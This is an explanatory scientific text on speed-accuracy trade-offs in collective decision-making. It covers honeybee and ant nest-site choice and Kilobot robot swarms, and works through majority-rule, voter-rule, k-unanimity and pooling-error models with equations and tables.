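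To test how well this works, Seeley and Buhrman gave swarms a choice of five nest boxes on an island with almost no natural cavities. Four boxes held 15 litres, which is rather cramped, and the fifth held 40. Scouts never found the large box first, yet the swarms chose it in four of five trials. Swarms choosing at random would do this well less than 1% of the time. But five trials are too few to show how accurate swarms usually are, and all five tested the same fairly easy choice.

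A honeybee swarm starts preparing to leave when a quorum of scouts has gathered at one site, whether or not the dancers agree. Biologists had long noticed that nearly all the dancers favour one site by the time a swarm leaves, so Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, tested whether agreement was necessary by offering swarms two excellent, identical boxes. The swarms began preparing to leave once 10 to 15 or more scouts were at one box together, even if other scouts were still dancing strongly for the other box. Because scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm, 15 bees at a box means that roughly 150 are visiting it.

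In 2004, Seeley and Visscher tested the quorum more directly by placing five identical boxes side by side. Scouts that would normally have gathered in one box spread out among the five, so a quorum took longer to form, although the site was just as attractive. The four swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave after discovering the site, compared with 196 when there was only one box. This is strong evidence that the quorum controls when a swarm leaves, but the experiment didn't test whether a larger quorum makes the swarm more accurate, because all the boxes were equally good.

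The evidence on accuracy comes from simulations that Passino and Seeley published in 2006. They modelled the behaviour of individual scouts and created "mutant" swarms by changing one habit at a time. Swarms with a small quorum decided quickly but often chose badly, and a larger quorum made them slower and more accurate. A quorum of 15 to 20 bees gave the best balance between speed and accuracy, close to the 10 to 20 at which real scouts start preparing the swarm for flight.

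Passino and Seeley also changed how quickly dances weakened. When dances faded faster than in real bees, decisions took longer because the swarm struggled to build a quorum at any site. When dances faded more slowly, several sites often reached a quorum at nearly the same time, and the decision failed. A loss of 15 to 20 dance circuits per visit worked well, and real bees lose about 15.

Passino and Seeley concluded that natural selection has tuned honeybees to balance speed and accuracy. Their model is somewhat credible because it reproduced results from six earlier studies of real swarms. But the best quorum depends on how much a bad nest harms a swarm compared with another hour exposed on a branch. A swarm in a storm, for example, should accept a smaller quorum than one in fine weather. A match between the best quorum in the simulations and the one observed in real swarms therefore supports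 their conclusion only if the relative harm assumed in the simulations was close to that in nature.

A quorum threshold can also be too high for a swarm to decide at all. In the equations of Nevai and colleagues, scouts divide their time between inspecting a site and dancing for it. If they spend equal time on each, only half of them can be at the site at any moment, even if every scout supports it. A swarm with a threshold above half then cannot sustain a quorum at any site, however good, provided that dances are short compared with the time bees spend resting and watching others.

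Honeybees, like ants, decide and move in separate stages. After a quorum forms, scouts make a high-pitched piping signal that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. This usually takes an hour or more, which gives the remaining dancers time to agree on the chosen site. When researchers have seen a swarm take off with its scouts still strongly divided, it could not fly away and had to settle again, so a swarm can lose time by deciding too quickly.

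### When ants become faster and more accurate

Stroeymeyt and colleagues showed that rock ants can partly avoid the trade-off by exploring before they need to move. They kept each colony in an intact nest for a week, in an arena with side chambers at either end, and then made it move. They tested every colony in both an "informed" condition, with at least one new nest in place throughout the week, and a "naïve" condition, with the new nests added only when the move began.

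In the first experiment, 24 colonies had one good nest to move to. Informed colonies found it and started carrying sooner, but the carrying itself took just as long. They were quicker when heading towards the familiar nest, but not when heading towards a dead end. Better exploration in general would have made them faster in both directions, so some ants must have known where the nest was.

The informed colonies also had higher quorum thresholds, even though they decided faster. This probably doesn't mean they were more cautious, because several ants were usually already in the familiar nest when the move began, and the measured threshold was about one ant higher for each extra ant there. These early arrivals don't fully explain the faster decision, because colonies with more of them did not start carrying any sooner.

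When 33 colonies chose between two equally good nests, informed colonies preferred the nest they already knew and were more cohesive than naïve colonies. Informed colonies were no faster overall, because 29 of the 33 and all the naïve colonies split between the nests at some point.

The third experiment tested speed and accuracy together, with 22 colonies choosing between a good nest and a mediocre one. Informed colonies, which had been able to explore both nests, moved faster than naïve colonies and put a larger share of their members and brood in the good nest, which was Stroeymeyt and colleagues' measure of accuracy. The evidence that informed colonies were more cohesive was weaker (p = 0.061). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many colonies chose the good nest, chose the mediocre one or split.

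The informed colonies had a week to gather evidence before timing began. The drift-diffusion model can show how much such a head start helps. The lone decider with a drift of 0.1 and thresholds at ±10 made 11.9% errors in 76 time units, but would make only 3.2% errors in 44 units if its evidence started at +5. Drift alone would take about 50 units to reach +5, so the head start does not reduce the total amount of observing. Ants still benefit, because exploring from a safe nest is far less risky than exploring after the nest has broken.

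Masuda and colleagues used their model to study when a speed-accuracy trade-off should appear even without prior knowledge. Their simulated colonies had 100 ants choosing between a good site and a poor one. Some ants accepted only the good site, while the rest accepted either. A colony had decided once a quorum of its ants, half by default, was at one site. In an infinitely large colony, the good site reaches the quorum first at any threshold, so errors in the simulations came from chance.

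Raising the quorum threshold made colonies slower and more accurate at every setting the researchers explored. Adding choosy ants also raised accuracy, but its effect on speed depended on how long these ants stayed at the poor site before leaving for the good one. The colony became faster if they left quickly, because they soon helped to form a quorum at the good site, and slower if they lingered, because their support came late.

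The number of scouts also had a mixed effect. Adding scouts often improved both speed and accuracy, as earlier experiments with real ants had found. A trade-off appeared mainly when ants recruited soon after accepting a site, choosy ants were slow to leave a poor site, and the quorum was small. With rough values estimated from real colonies, the model predicts no trade-off when either the number of scouts or the share of choosy ants changes. Whether ants face a speed–accuracy trade-off therefore depends on which part of their behaviour changes.

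Masuda and colleagues found that both speed and accuracy improved when choosy ants left the poor site sooner, but their model may make changing sites look too easy. In *Noise, cost and speed-accuracy trade-offs* (2006), which models the same species, making ants more willing to change their decisions could not improve overall accuracy without slowing the colony. The results probably differ because the 2006 model treats each assessment as noisy and time-consuming, whereas the choosy ants in the later model never mistake a poor site for a good one and spend no time travelling.

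The later model also predicts that colonies will do worse if ants cannot move from the poor site to the good one. Real colonies did no worse when researchers kept individual ants from comparing nests, but the experiment used only six colonies and could easily have missed a difference.

A 2026 experiment on acorn ants, a related species, seems at first to be another exception. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* describes tests in which ten colonies chose between pairs of nests that differed in one or more of brightness, cavity height and entrance width. Colonies more often picked the nest that the researchers expected to be better when the nests differed in all three ways than when they differed in one, but the time until carrying began did not change significantly.

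The difference in brightness, rather than the number of differences, may have helped the colonies choose. Brightness varied in both tests with three differences and in neither test with one, and colonies almost always chose the dark nest when brightness varied. When the nests differed only in height and entrance width, half the colonies did not move, and all those that did chose the supposedly worse nest. The experimenters had given tall and short nests similar volumes, so the short ones had twice the floor area. The ants may have wanted the extra floor space, in which case the experimenters counted a sensible choice as an error.

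The result for speed is also uncertain. The effect of the number of differences had a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and ten small colonies are too few to rule out a change in either direction. More importantly, the experiment changed the difficulty of the choice, so greater accuracy without a delay is compatible with a speed–accuracy trade-off. To test for the trade-off, researchers would need to offer the same pair of nests and vary how long the colony took to decide.

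## Why does a robot swarm decide faster but less accurately when each robot consults more neighbours?

If each robot follows the majority of the opinions it hears, consulting more neighbours makes the swarm decide faster, but the better option needs more initial support to win. A higher quorum threshold has the opposite effect on an ant colony, which waits for more ants to approve a nest and so decides more slowly but makes fewer mistakes. The main evidence for the effect in robots is the experiment in which 100 robots chose between site A (quality 1) and site B (quality 0.5), together with the models built around it.

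### What each robot does

The robots were Kilobots, which are 3.3 centimetres across, cost about €110 each and shuffle on vibrating legs at about a centimetre per second. A Kilobot can measure light and exchange short infrared messages with nearby robots, but it can't sense a wall. Valentini and colleagues put 100 of them in an arena 190 centimetres long and 100 wide. The robots moved towards a lamp at site A's end to reach A and away from it to reach B. Kilobots can't judge a site's quality, so the researchers placed more Kilobots upside down under the transparent floor to broadcast each site's name and quality to visiting robots.

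Each robot alternates between exploring its site and advertising it in the nest, so it is always in one of four states: advertising A, advertising B, exploring A or exploring B. It can change its opinion only as it leaves the nest, when it applies the majority rule. A site's quality affects the decision only through how long robots advertise it.

Two details of the program help prevent bias in each robot's count of opinions. Each robot broadcasts a random identification number with its opinion, so that a neighbour doesn't count the same robot twice. Each robot also advertises for a random time that varies around the average for its site, which stops the robots from moving in step. If all the robots came back from A together, they would crowd into one side of the nest and receive mostly each other's opinions.

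### How the majority rule changes the odds

Let G be the number of opinions that a robot counts, including its own. With G = 3, a robot that supports B hears two neighbours and switches only if both support A, because a single vote for A would leave B ahead by two to one. If p is the share of messages that favour A, then

chance that a B-supporter switches to A = p²

chance that an A-supporter switches to B = (1 − p)²

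Under the voter rule, the robot copies one neighbour, so the chances are simply p and 1 − p.

Suppose a swarm with a quality ratio (Q) of 0.5 is evenly split, and each A-supporter sends twice as many messages as each B-supporter, so two thirds of the messages favour A. Under the majority rule with G = 3, a B-supporter switches with probability 4/9 and an A-supporter with probability 1/9. Under the voter rule, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The majority rule produces fewer switches, but B-supporters are four times as likely to switch as A-supporters, instead of twice as likely.

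At first, these two differences cancel out. If 100 robots are evenly split and all update at once, the voter rule moves about 33 of them to A and 17 to B, while the majority rule moves about 22 to A and 6 to B. Site A gains about 17 supporters either way. The majority rule pulls ahead in the next round, when 80% of the messages favour A. The voter rule then moves 20% of A's supporters to B, while the majority rule moves only 4%, because few of them hear two B-supporters.

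For any odd G, a robot switches to A if at least (G + 1)/2 of its G − 1 neighbours support A. The probability is

Σ C(G − 1, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(G − 1 − i), for i from (G + 1)/2 to G − 1,

where C(G − 1, i) is the number of ways to pick i neighbours out of G − 1. The table applies this formula to swarms with Q = 0.5, using the simplifications that all robots update at once and that each A-supporter sends twice as many messages as each B-supporter. The second and third columns give the chances of switching when two thirds of the messages favour A.

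| Rule | B-supporter switches | A-supporter switches | Support for A two rounds after an even split | Support for A one round after starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter rule | 67% | 33% | 80% | 40% |
| Majority, G = 3 | 44% | 11% | 85% | 28% |
| Majority, G = 5 | 59% | 11% | 96% | 27% |
| Majority, G = 9 | 74% | 9% | over 99% | 23% |

Consulting more neighbours speeds up the decision because a small sample often misrepresents the swarm. When two thirds of the messages favour A, a robot with eight neighbours is much more likely to find a clear majority for A than a robot with four.

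The last column shows the drawback. When only 25% of the swarm supports A, its longer advertising raises its share of the messages to 40%, which is still a minority. With G = 3, an A-supporter switches with probability 0.36 and a B-supporter with probability 0.16, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 under the voter rule. The majority rule thus widens B's advantage from 3:2 to 9:4. Site A still gains a little ground, because B has three times as many supporters to lose. With G = 9, the probabilities are 0.59 and 0.17, and A loses more supporters than it gains, because each robot gets a more accurate picture of its neighbours' opinions and most of those neighbours favour the worse site.

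### What the 100 robots showed

Valentini and colleagues tested the effect of group size by limiting how many opinions a robot could count. They set the limit at either 5, including the robot's own opinion, or 25, which was effectively no limit because robots rarely had that many neighbours in range. In the runs that measured group size, robots counted an average of 4.4 opinions with the lower limit and 8.57 with the higher one. Each setting had ten 90-minute runs, and every run started with 50 robots favouring each site.

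Support for the better site passed 90% after about 70 minutes with the lower limit and about 60 minutes with the higher one. In the 2016 analysis of these runs, Valentini and colleagues estimated that the swarm took 66 to 80 minutes with the lower limit and 55 to 69 with the higher one. The difference in how quickly support grew was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The robots therefore decided faster with nearly twice as many neighbours' opinions, but only by about ten minutes, and ten runs per setting are too few to measure the gain precisely.

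The experiment did not show a loss of accuracy, because a large majority supported the better site at the end of every run. Ten correct decisions out of ten don't prove that a swarm is always right, since one that chose correctly only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of that result. But the swarm probably got a perfect score mainly because the test was easy, with one site twice as good as the other and equal support for both at the start. The evidence that larger groups are less accurate comes from the models.

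### How larger groups make the better site harder to choose

The mean-field model follows four shares of the swarm. Let x and y be the shares advertising A and B, and let u and v be the shares exploring A and B. If g is the average advertising time for a site of quality 1 and τ is the average length of a trip, then the shares change at these rates:

x′ = u/τ − x/g

y′ = v/τ − y/(Qg)

u′ = (1 − s)x/g + ry/(Qg) − u/τ

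v′ = sx/g + (1 − r)y/(Qg) − v/τ

Here r is the chance that a B-supporter switches to A when it leaves the nest, and s is the chance that an A-supporter switches to B. The first two equations describe robots returning from a site and leaving the nest. The last two add up the robots that set out for each site, whether they have just switched or kept their opinion, and subtract those that return. In the experiment, g was 8.4 minutes and τ was about 6.1.

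Site A gains support when the rate of switching to A, ry/(Qg), is greater than the rate of switching to B, sx/g. The share of messages for A is p = x/(x + y). Under the voter rule, r = p and s = 1 − p, so the rate of switching to A is always 1/Q times the rate of switching to B. With Q = 0.5, switches to A are twice as common, however few robots support A. An infinitely large swarm using the voter rule therefore always chooses A, the better site, unless every robot starts out supporting B.

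With the majority rule and G = 3, the ratio of the two rates is x/(Qy), so it depends on the current split. A loses support if fewer than Qy robots are advertising it. At exactly Qy the two rates are equal, and this is the balance point between the two stable outcomes. A lone supporter of A in a swarm that has settled on B can't win anyone over, because a B-supporter needs to hear at least two votes for A to switch.

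Solving the equations with the times from the experiment gives the share of the swarm that has to support A at the balance point:

| Opinions counted (G) | Q = 0.5 | Q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 46% |
| 5 | 30% | 47% |
| 9 | 33% | 48% |
| Very many | 41% | 49% |

These figures are higher than the simplified example would suggest, because in that example each A-supporter sends twice as many messages as a B-supporter. With the times from the experiment, an A-supporter spends about 58% of its time advertising and a B-supporter about 41%, a ratio of only about 1.4 to 1. B-supporters also reconsider their opinions more often, which helps A but doesn't fully make up for the lower ratio. Valentini and colleagues found that the border between the two outcomes rises roughly with the logarithm of G.

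Consulting more neighbours reduces accuracy more when the choice is easy. With Q = 0.5 and G = 3, the better site can overcome a large initial disadvantage, so accuracy has more room to fall. With Q = 0.9, the better site needs nearly half the swarm to favour it at the start even when robots consult only two neighbours, and consulting more makes little difference. The swarm still decides faster, so a designer who expects the options to be similar can let robots consult more neighbours with little loss of accuracy.

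According to Valentini and colleagues, each doubling of the number of neighbours gives only about half the speed-up of the previous doubling. At any group size, swarms that start close to the balance point take longest to decide, because the robots switching to one option nearly cancel out those switching to the other.

Even values of G are an exception to the pattern. With G = 4, a robot keeps its opinion when the vote is tied at two each, so it switches only if all three neighbours disagree with it. With Q = 0.5, this puts the balance point at 33%, higher than for G = 3 or G = 5 and about the same as for G = 9. The swarm also takes longer to decide. Ties preserve the current split, which helps whichever site already has more supporters. Real robots can't control how many neighbours are in range, so those with an average group size of 4.4 must sometimes have counted an even number of votes.

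In 2015, Valentini and colleagues suggested that breaking ties at random might help. In their equations, this would lower the balance point for G = 4 from 33% to 23%, which is better than even the balance point for G = 3. Random tie-breaking makes the majority rule behave a little more like the voter rule. Reina and colleagues later combined the two rules in a single model.

### What chance does to a swarm of 100

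To measure the effect of chance, Valentini and colleagues ran 25,000 simulations for each combination of group size, starting split and quality. As in the mean-field model, larger groups were faster and less accurate, and groups of even size did worse than groups with one member more or fewer.

These simulations help explain why the physical robots never chose the wrong site. With Q = 0.5 and G = 9, a swarm that starts with 50 supporters of A has to lose about 17 of them before switches to B become more common than switches to A. With Q = 0.9, it would have to lose only two or three. An experiment with qualities of 1 and 0.9 would therefore have tested accuracy much better, although it would also have taken longer.

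The voter rule protects the better site far more strongly. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014), in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, had already combined it with quality-dependent advertising in a method they call the weighted voter model. The robots follow the same cycle as in the later experiment, but each copies a random neighbour before leaving the nest. Because switches to A are always 1/Q times as common as switches to B, the number of A's supporters follows a random walk with a constant bias. If n of the N robots support A at the start, the standard formula for such a walk gives

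probability of choosing A = (1 − Qⁿ) / (1 − Qᴺ).

With Q = 0.9, a swarm that starts evenly split chooses correctly 63% of the time if it has 10 robots and 99.5% of the time if it has 100. If only 30 of the 100 robots support A at first, the swarm still chooses correctly about 96% of the time, whereas under the majority rule it would almost certainly choose B.

The formula also fits several results from the 2014 simulations, which represented robots as moving points. Valentini and colleagues found that larger swarms were more accurate and that communication range did not affect accuracy. If opinions are well mixed, a robot that copies one random neighbour is no more likely to copy an A-supporter when it has 20 neighbours than when it has two. A short range slowed the decision, especially in small swarms, where robots were sparse and could have nobody to copy.

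Noisy readings hardly affected the weighted voter model. In one test, the sites had qualities of 1 and about 0.97, and the readings had random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, more than six times the difference between the sites. The swarms were as accurate as they were without noise and took about as long. Robots advertise for too long when they overestimate a site's quality and too briefly when they underestimate it, but these errors average out over many visits, so the average advertising times still reflect the true qualities.

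*Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception* (2023) summarises the usual view that the voter rule is accurate but slow, while the majority rule is fast but less accurate. The simulations of 100 robots show that which rule is more accurate depends on how many robots initially support each option. With G = 5, the voter rule was generally more accurate when fewer than 50 robots initially supported A. When more than 50 did, the majority rule was about as accurate, and it was more accurate for the hardest choice (Q = 0.99). With 60 initial supporters and Q = 0.99, the formula gives the voter rule only a 71% chance of choosing A, because the difference in quality is too small to outweigh chance. The majority rule does better here because it amplifies the initial lead of A, which is the better option.

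In simulations of the robot experiment, with an even start and one site twice as good as the other, the majority rule was 1.89 times as fast as the voter rule and equally accurate. With Q = 0.99, it was about twenty times as fast. The mean-field equations gave an advantage of up to a thousandfold in extreme cases, but they leave out the random fluctuations that eventually bring a finite swarm to agreement even when the sites are almost equal.

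These comparisons of the two rules all come from models. Valentini and colleagues did not test the voter rule on the 100 Kilobots, partly because they could not have done enough runs for a meaningful statistical test. The robots' batteries last only a few hours, so there is a practical reason to prefer the faster rule. Zakir and colleagues later compared the voter rule with cross-inhibition, in which a robot that hears a conflicting opinion first becomes undecided.

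### Why the robots were slower than the model

The physical swarm ran about three times more slowly than the mean-field model predicted, and it also started late. The delay occurred because the real robots began by treating both sites as equally good, whereas every robot in the model knows the quality of its site from the start. The real robots could not favour A until they had finished their first period of advertising and visited a site.

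Valentini and colleagues suspected that poor mixing caused the rest of the slowdown. Robots returning from A, for example, enter the nest on A's side, so a B-supporter on the far side may hear mostly other B-supporters and keep its opinion, even if A is ahead in the swarm as a whole. The robots wandered around the nest while advertising to limit this problem. The researchers tried average advertising times of 300, 400 and 500 seconds, and chose the longest because opinions looked well mixed. Even longer advertising would have improved mixing further but lengthened each run, and much shorter advertising could have left the swarm stuck in separate clusters.

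This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how well opinions were mixed, which would have tested it. The researchers found the factor of three by adjusting the model's timescale by hand, and they expected other set-ups to need a different factor. The 2015 and 2016 papers also correct for the initial delay by different amounts, about 25 minutes and 8 minutes respectively. The rescaled simulations matched the average course of the runs and how much the runs varied. The models therefore seem to describe the order of events well, but a designer could not have used them to predict that the decision would take an hour.

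The robots spent part of the hour travelling. Each made only about seven trips in 90 minutes, so it had visited a site four or five times by the time the swarm reached 90% agreement. Faster robots could have made the same number of visits in much less time.

### Requiring several neighbours to agree

Under another rule, called k-unanimity, a robot switches to another option only after meeting k robots in a row that support it. Scheidler, Brutschy and colleagues (2016) used this rule in *The k-unanimity rule for self-organized decision-making in swarms of robots* to let a swarm find the faster of two actions without measuring how long either takes. In three sets of experiments, real robots used the rule to choose the shorter of two paths. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* describes k as a setting that designers can use to adjust speed and accuracy.

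With k = 1, the robot copies the last robot it met, as under the voter rule. With k = 2, it switches if two others both disagree with it, as under the majority rule with G = 3. With more neighbours, the k-based rule and the majority rule differ. If two thirds of the robots it meets favour A, a B-supporter that consults four neighbours switches with probability 0.59 under the majority rule, but only 0.20 if all four must favour A.

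In the path experiments, the shorter path has an advantage because robots that take it return more often and meet others more often. Suppose a round trip takes 10 minutes by the short path and 15 by the long one, and 50 robots use each path. Every minute, 5 robots return by the short path and 3.3 by the long one, so 60% of the robots that others meet have taken the short path. If every returning robot checks its last k encounters, and those encounters reflect the current traffic, the numbers of switches are as follows.

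| k | Switches to the short path per minute | Switches to the long path per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

With k = 1, the swarm favours neither path. Robots on the short path are more visible, but they also return more often and so have more chances to switch away, and the two effects cancel exactly. With k = 2, the short path gains 0.4 robots per minute. With k = 5, it gains about half as many, but five out of six switches are to the short path, so a run of unlucky encounters is less likely to lead the swarm to choose the long path.

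A larger k doesn't help if too few robots start on the short path. In this example, the two paths have equal traffic when 40% of the robots use the short one, and below that share any k above 1 pushes the swarm towards the long path. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Scheidler, Brutschy and colleagues (2011) also mark a single critical share of 40% for several values of k.

When a swarm starts evenly split, robots that check more neighbours before switching can reach a decision faster or slower, depending on how many of those neighbours must agree. If a majority must agree, switching becomes easier when the swarm already leans one way, whereas if all must agree, every switch becomes rarer.

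## How can errors in counting neighbours' opinions make a group more accurate?

A member that counts its neighbours' opinions perfectly always joins the majority, so it never adopts a minority opinion, even a correct one. A member that miscounts can join the minority. Supporters of the better option advertise for longer, so when an option is rare, a miscounting member is more likely to adopt it if it is the better one. In a large group, a moderate error rate lets the better option win from almost any starting split, but a high rate leaves the group divided.

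Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision making*, using a model that puts the majority rule and the voter rule on a single scale. In the simplest version, every member can hear every other, but they also studied networks in which members hear only a few others. Each member supports either A, the better option, or B.

### From the majority rule to the voter rule and beyond

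The position on the scale is the pooling error, α. If x is the share of messages in favour of an opinion, a member that updates adopts that opinion with probability

P_α(x) = ½ − ½(1 − 2x)^α, when x is at most ½

P_α(x) = ½ + ½(2x − 1)^α, when x is more than ½.

The table gives this probability for four values of α.

| Share of messages for an opinion | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
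| 10% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 0% | 28% | 40% | 48% |
| 60% | 100% | 72% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

With α = 0, the member always follows the majority. With α = 1, it follows the voter rule, adopting each opinion with a probability proportional to the number of messages supporting it. As α rises above 1, the messages influence its choice less and less, until at very large values it chooses almost at random. Reina and colleagues treat α as a measure of how little effort a member makes, because counting every neighbour's opinion takes more work than copying one neighbour's.

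When an opinion is rare, the formula is close to αx, so a member with α = 0.5 adopts that opinion about half as often as it would under the voter rule, and a member with α = 2 adopts it about twice as often.

The two halves of the formula mirror each other, so the chances of adopting A and B always add up to one, and a member's new opinion does not depend on its old one. Let a be the share of the group that supports A, and let each member update once per unit of time on average. A gains (1 − a)P_α(p) from B's supporters and loses a(1 − P_α(p)) of its own, which simplifies to

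da/dt = P_α(p) − a, where p = a / (a + Q(1 − a)).

Here p is the share of messages for A and Q is the quality ratio, as before.

### Which agreements last

If everyone supports the same option, nobody hears a message for the other one, so full agreement is an equilibrium for any α. We can test whether it is stable by adding a few dissenters and seeing whether their number grows.

Start with a group that has agreed on B, and let a tiny share ε switch to A. They send a share of about ε/Q of the messages, because A's supporters advertise more. A member that updates then adopts A with probability αε/Q, so

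dε/dt = (α/Q − 1)ε.

The dissenters multiply if α is greater than Q and die out if it is smaller. In a group that has agreed on A, a share ε of B-supporters sends only about Qε of the messages, which gives

dε/dt = (αQ − 1)ε.

These dissenters multiply only if α is greater than 1/Q. Since Q is less than 1, the better option's supporters can spread at a lower pooling error than the worse option's. There are three possible results:

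- If α is below Q, both agreements are stable. A balance point lies between them, and the starting split determines which option wins.
- If α is between Q and 1/Q, only agreement on A is stable, and A wins from any start in which it has some support.
- If α is above 1/Q, neither agreement is stable, and the group settles into a lasting split.

For a fairly easy choice, with Q = 0.5, the safe range of α runs from 0.5 to 2. With Q = 0.9 it runs from 0.9 to 1.11, and with Q = 0.99 only from 0.99 to 1.01. Only the voter rule's value, α = 1, is always inside the range, so it is the natural choice for a designer who has a large swarm and doesn't know how similar the options will be. A value outside the range does less harm when the range is narrow, because the two options are then almost equally good.

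The result depends on the kind of mistake members make. Reina and colleagues suggest that pooling errors could arise when members sample only some of their neighbours or occasionally record an opinion wrongly. But sampling a few neighbours doesn't always have the effect the formula describes. If A has 1% of the messages, a member that follows the majority of three random messages adopts A only 0.03% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the formula with α = 0.5. In a large group whose members correctly count three or more messages, support for A always disappears if only a few members hold it, as it did in the equations for the 100 robots.

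The formula better fits a member that usually follows the majority of the whole group but copies a single random message with probability α. This member gives a rare opinion the same chance of being adopted as the formula does, so A can still spread from a few supporters once α is above Q. But α is a probability here and can't exceed 1, so the group never reaches the border at 1/Q, where deadlock begins. Misreading a message has a different effect, because it can introduce an opinion that nobody holds. Zakir and colleagues warn that real swarms will face such interference.

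### How much error a hard choice needs

With Q = 0.9, A needs initial support from more than Q/(1 + Q) of the group, or 47.4%, under the majority rule (α = 0). Under the voter rule (α = 1), any initial support is enough. Solving the equation for values of α between 0 and 1 shows how this requirement changes and how long a group that already leans towards A takes to agree.

| Pooling error α | Initial support A needs | Updates per member for support to rise from 60% to 99% |
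|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 47.2% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 43.5% | 15 |
| 0.89 | 26% | 21 |
| 1 | Any | 41 |

Going halfway from the majority rule to the voter rule barely changes accuracy. Nearly all of the improvement comes as α approaches 0.9. The change at the other border is just as sudden. With α = 1.1 the group still agrees on A, but with α = 1.2 it gets stuck at 56% support for A, and with α = 2 at just over 50%.

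A designer therefore can't expect a small amount of miscounting to make a swarm slightly more accurate. For a hard choice, the amount of miscounting has to be nearly right, and the group takes about ten times as long to agree as it would under the majority rule.

### What happened in the simulations

Reina and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating 500 members who could all hear one another. In one set of runs, they used Q = 0.9 and started with only 100 members supporting A. They tried values of α from 0 to 2, with 21 runs of 50,000 time steps for each. When α was below 0.9, the group agreed on B. Between 0.9 and 1.11, it agreed on A, apart from small deviations that they attributed to the group's finite size. Above 1.11, it fluctuated around the split that the equation predicts.

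Another set of runs varied Q as well as α, with 100 runs for each combination. The initial number of A-supporters was random, with every number from 0 to 500 equally likely. Groups with a low pooling error agreed quickly but often chose B, especially when the options were similar. Groups reliably chose A over the widest range of quality ratios at α = 1, but they took longer to agree. When α was well above 1 and the choice was hard, groups were still divided after 50,000 steps rather than agreeing on B.

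Reina and colleagues call the decisions of groups with a low pooling error "more democratic". With α = 0 and Q = 0.9, the option that most members support at the start wins, unless A starts with between 47.4% and 50% of the group, in which case A wins from a minority. The voter rule can overturn a large initial majority for B, which is desirable if the aim is to find the better site but less so if the initial opinions reflect what members want.

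### How chance misleads small groups

The equation leaves out chance, which can lead a group to the worse option even under the voter rule. We can calculate how likely this is from the model's switching rates. With α = 1, the number of A-supporters rises by one at a rate proportional to a(1 − a) and falls by one at Q times that rate, whatever the split.

Let hᵢ be the chance that A eventually wins when it has i supporters in a group of N. The next change is a gain with probability 1/(1 + Q) and a loss with probability Q/(1 + Q), which means that

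hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ = Q(hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁).

Each further supporter therefore improves A's chances by Q times as much as the one before. Since h₀ is 0 and h_N is 1, adding up the steps gives the same formula as for the weighted voter model:

hᵢ = (1 − Qⁱ) / (1 − Qᴺ).

With Q = 0.9, A wins 74% of the time when it starts with 10 supporters in a group of 20, compared with 99.5% when it starts with 50 in a group of 100. These figures are calculated from the model, and Reina and colleagues did not measure them in their simulations.

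In a large group, A's chance of winning depends on how many supporters it starts with, not on their share of the group. With Q = 0.9, a single supporter has only a 10% chance of winning the whole group over to A, whether the group has 500 members or 5,000. Ten supporters have a 65% chance, and 22 have a 90% chance. The equation's prediction that A wins from any start therefore fails when A, the better option, has only just been discovered.

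Even a large group can make mistakes if the options are close enough. With Q = 0.99 and 250 of the 500 members initially supporting A, the voter rule picks A 92.5% of the time. The majority rule would always pick A from the same start in this model, because every member counts all the messages correctly and slightly more than half of them are for A.

### How much depends on the starting split

Reina and colleagues made every initial level of support equally likely, so many of their runs began with a large majority for the worse option, which is a severe test for the majority rule. The next table gives the chance of choosing A, calculated from the model with Q = 0.9, for three kinds of start.

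| Initial supporters of A | 20 members, α = 0 | 20 members, α = 1 | 500 members, α = 0 | 500 members, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number equally likely | 52% | 66% | 53% | 98% |
| Each member tosses a coin | 59% | 73% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| Exactly half | 100% | 74% | 100% | Over 99.9% |

In a group of 500, the advantage of the voter rule shrinks from 45 percentage points to 11 if each member tosses a coin for its first opinion, and disappears if the group starts evenly split. In a group of 20 that starts evenly split, the voter rule is much worse. Larger groups gain more from coin tosses because the share of A-supporters stays closer to half. In a group of 5,000, the majority rule would fail about once in 10,000 decisions.

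Members may also start with some information. If each of 500 members inspects a site and has a 55% chance of initially favouring A, the majority rule picks A more than 99.9% of the time. In that case, errors in counting neighbours' opinions don't make the group more accurate, and the decision takes ten times as long.

The voter rule is more useful when the first opinions are misleading. The swarms that Seeley and Buhrman watched never found the best nest box first, so the worse boxes had a head start. A worse site would also have a head start among robots if it were closer to their nest. The effect of errors in pooling opinions on a group's accuracy therefore depends on how the group forms its first opinions, which the experimenter chooses in the model.

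### Does the extra time make the group more accurate?

In the model, the groups that choose well from a bad start are also the slow ones. Reina and colleagues attribute the accuracy to longer deliberation, but their equation suggests a different cause.

If every member of a majority-rule group updates half as often, the right-hand side of the equation halves, and the group takes twice as long to decide from any starting point. The equilibria stay the same, so A still needs 47.4% support to win when Q = 0.9, and the group is no more accurate. Similarly, a voter-rule group whose members updated ten times as often would finish about as quickly as a majority-rule group and would be just as accurate as before.

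Such frequent updating might even take less time. To go from 60% to 99% support in a group of 500, each member that follows the majority reads 499 opinions at each of about four updates, roughly 2,000 in all. A member that uses the voter rule, copying one neighbour at a time, reads about 41. If reading messages takes up most of the time, the voter rule could be faster. Robots that have to travel to a site between updates would not get this benefit.

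Values of α between the two rules also count against the explanation. Raising α from 0 to 0.8 makes the group nearly four times slower but lowers the support that A needs by only four percentage points. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 makes the group less than three times slower and removes the requirement. Above 1/Q, the group can deliberate indefinitely without agreeing.

Members of these groups learn nothing about the options while they deliberate. The qualities of the two options are fixed from the start, and so is the rate at which each side advertises. In the drift-diffusion model, by contrast, waiting improves accuracy because new evidence keeps arriving.

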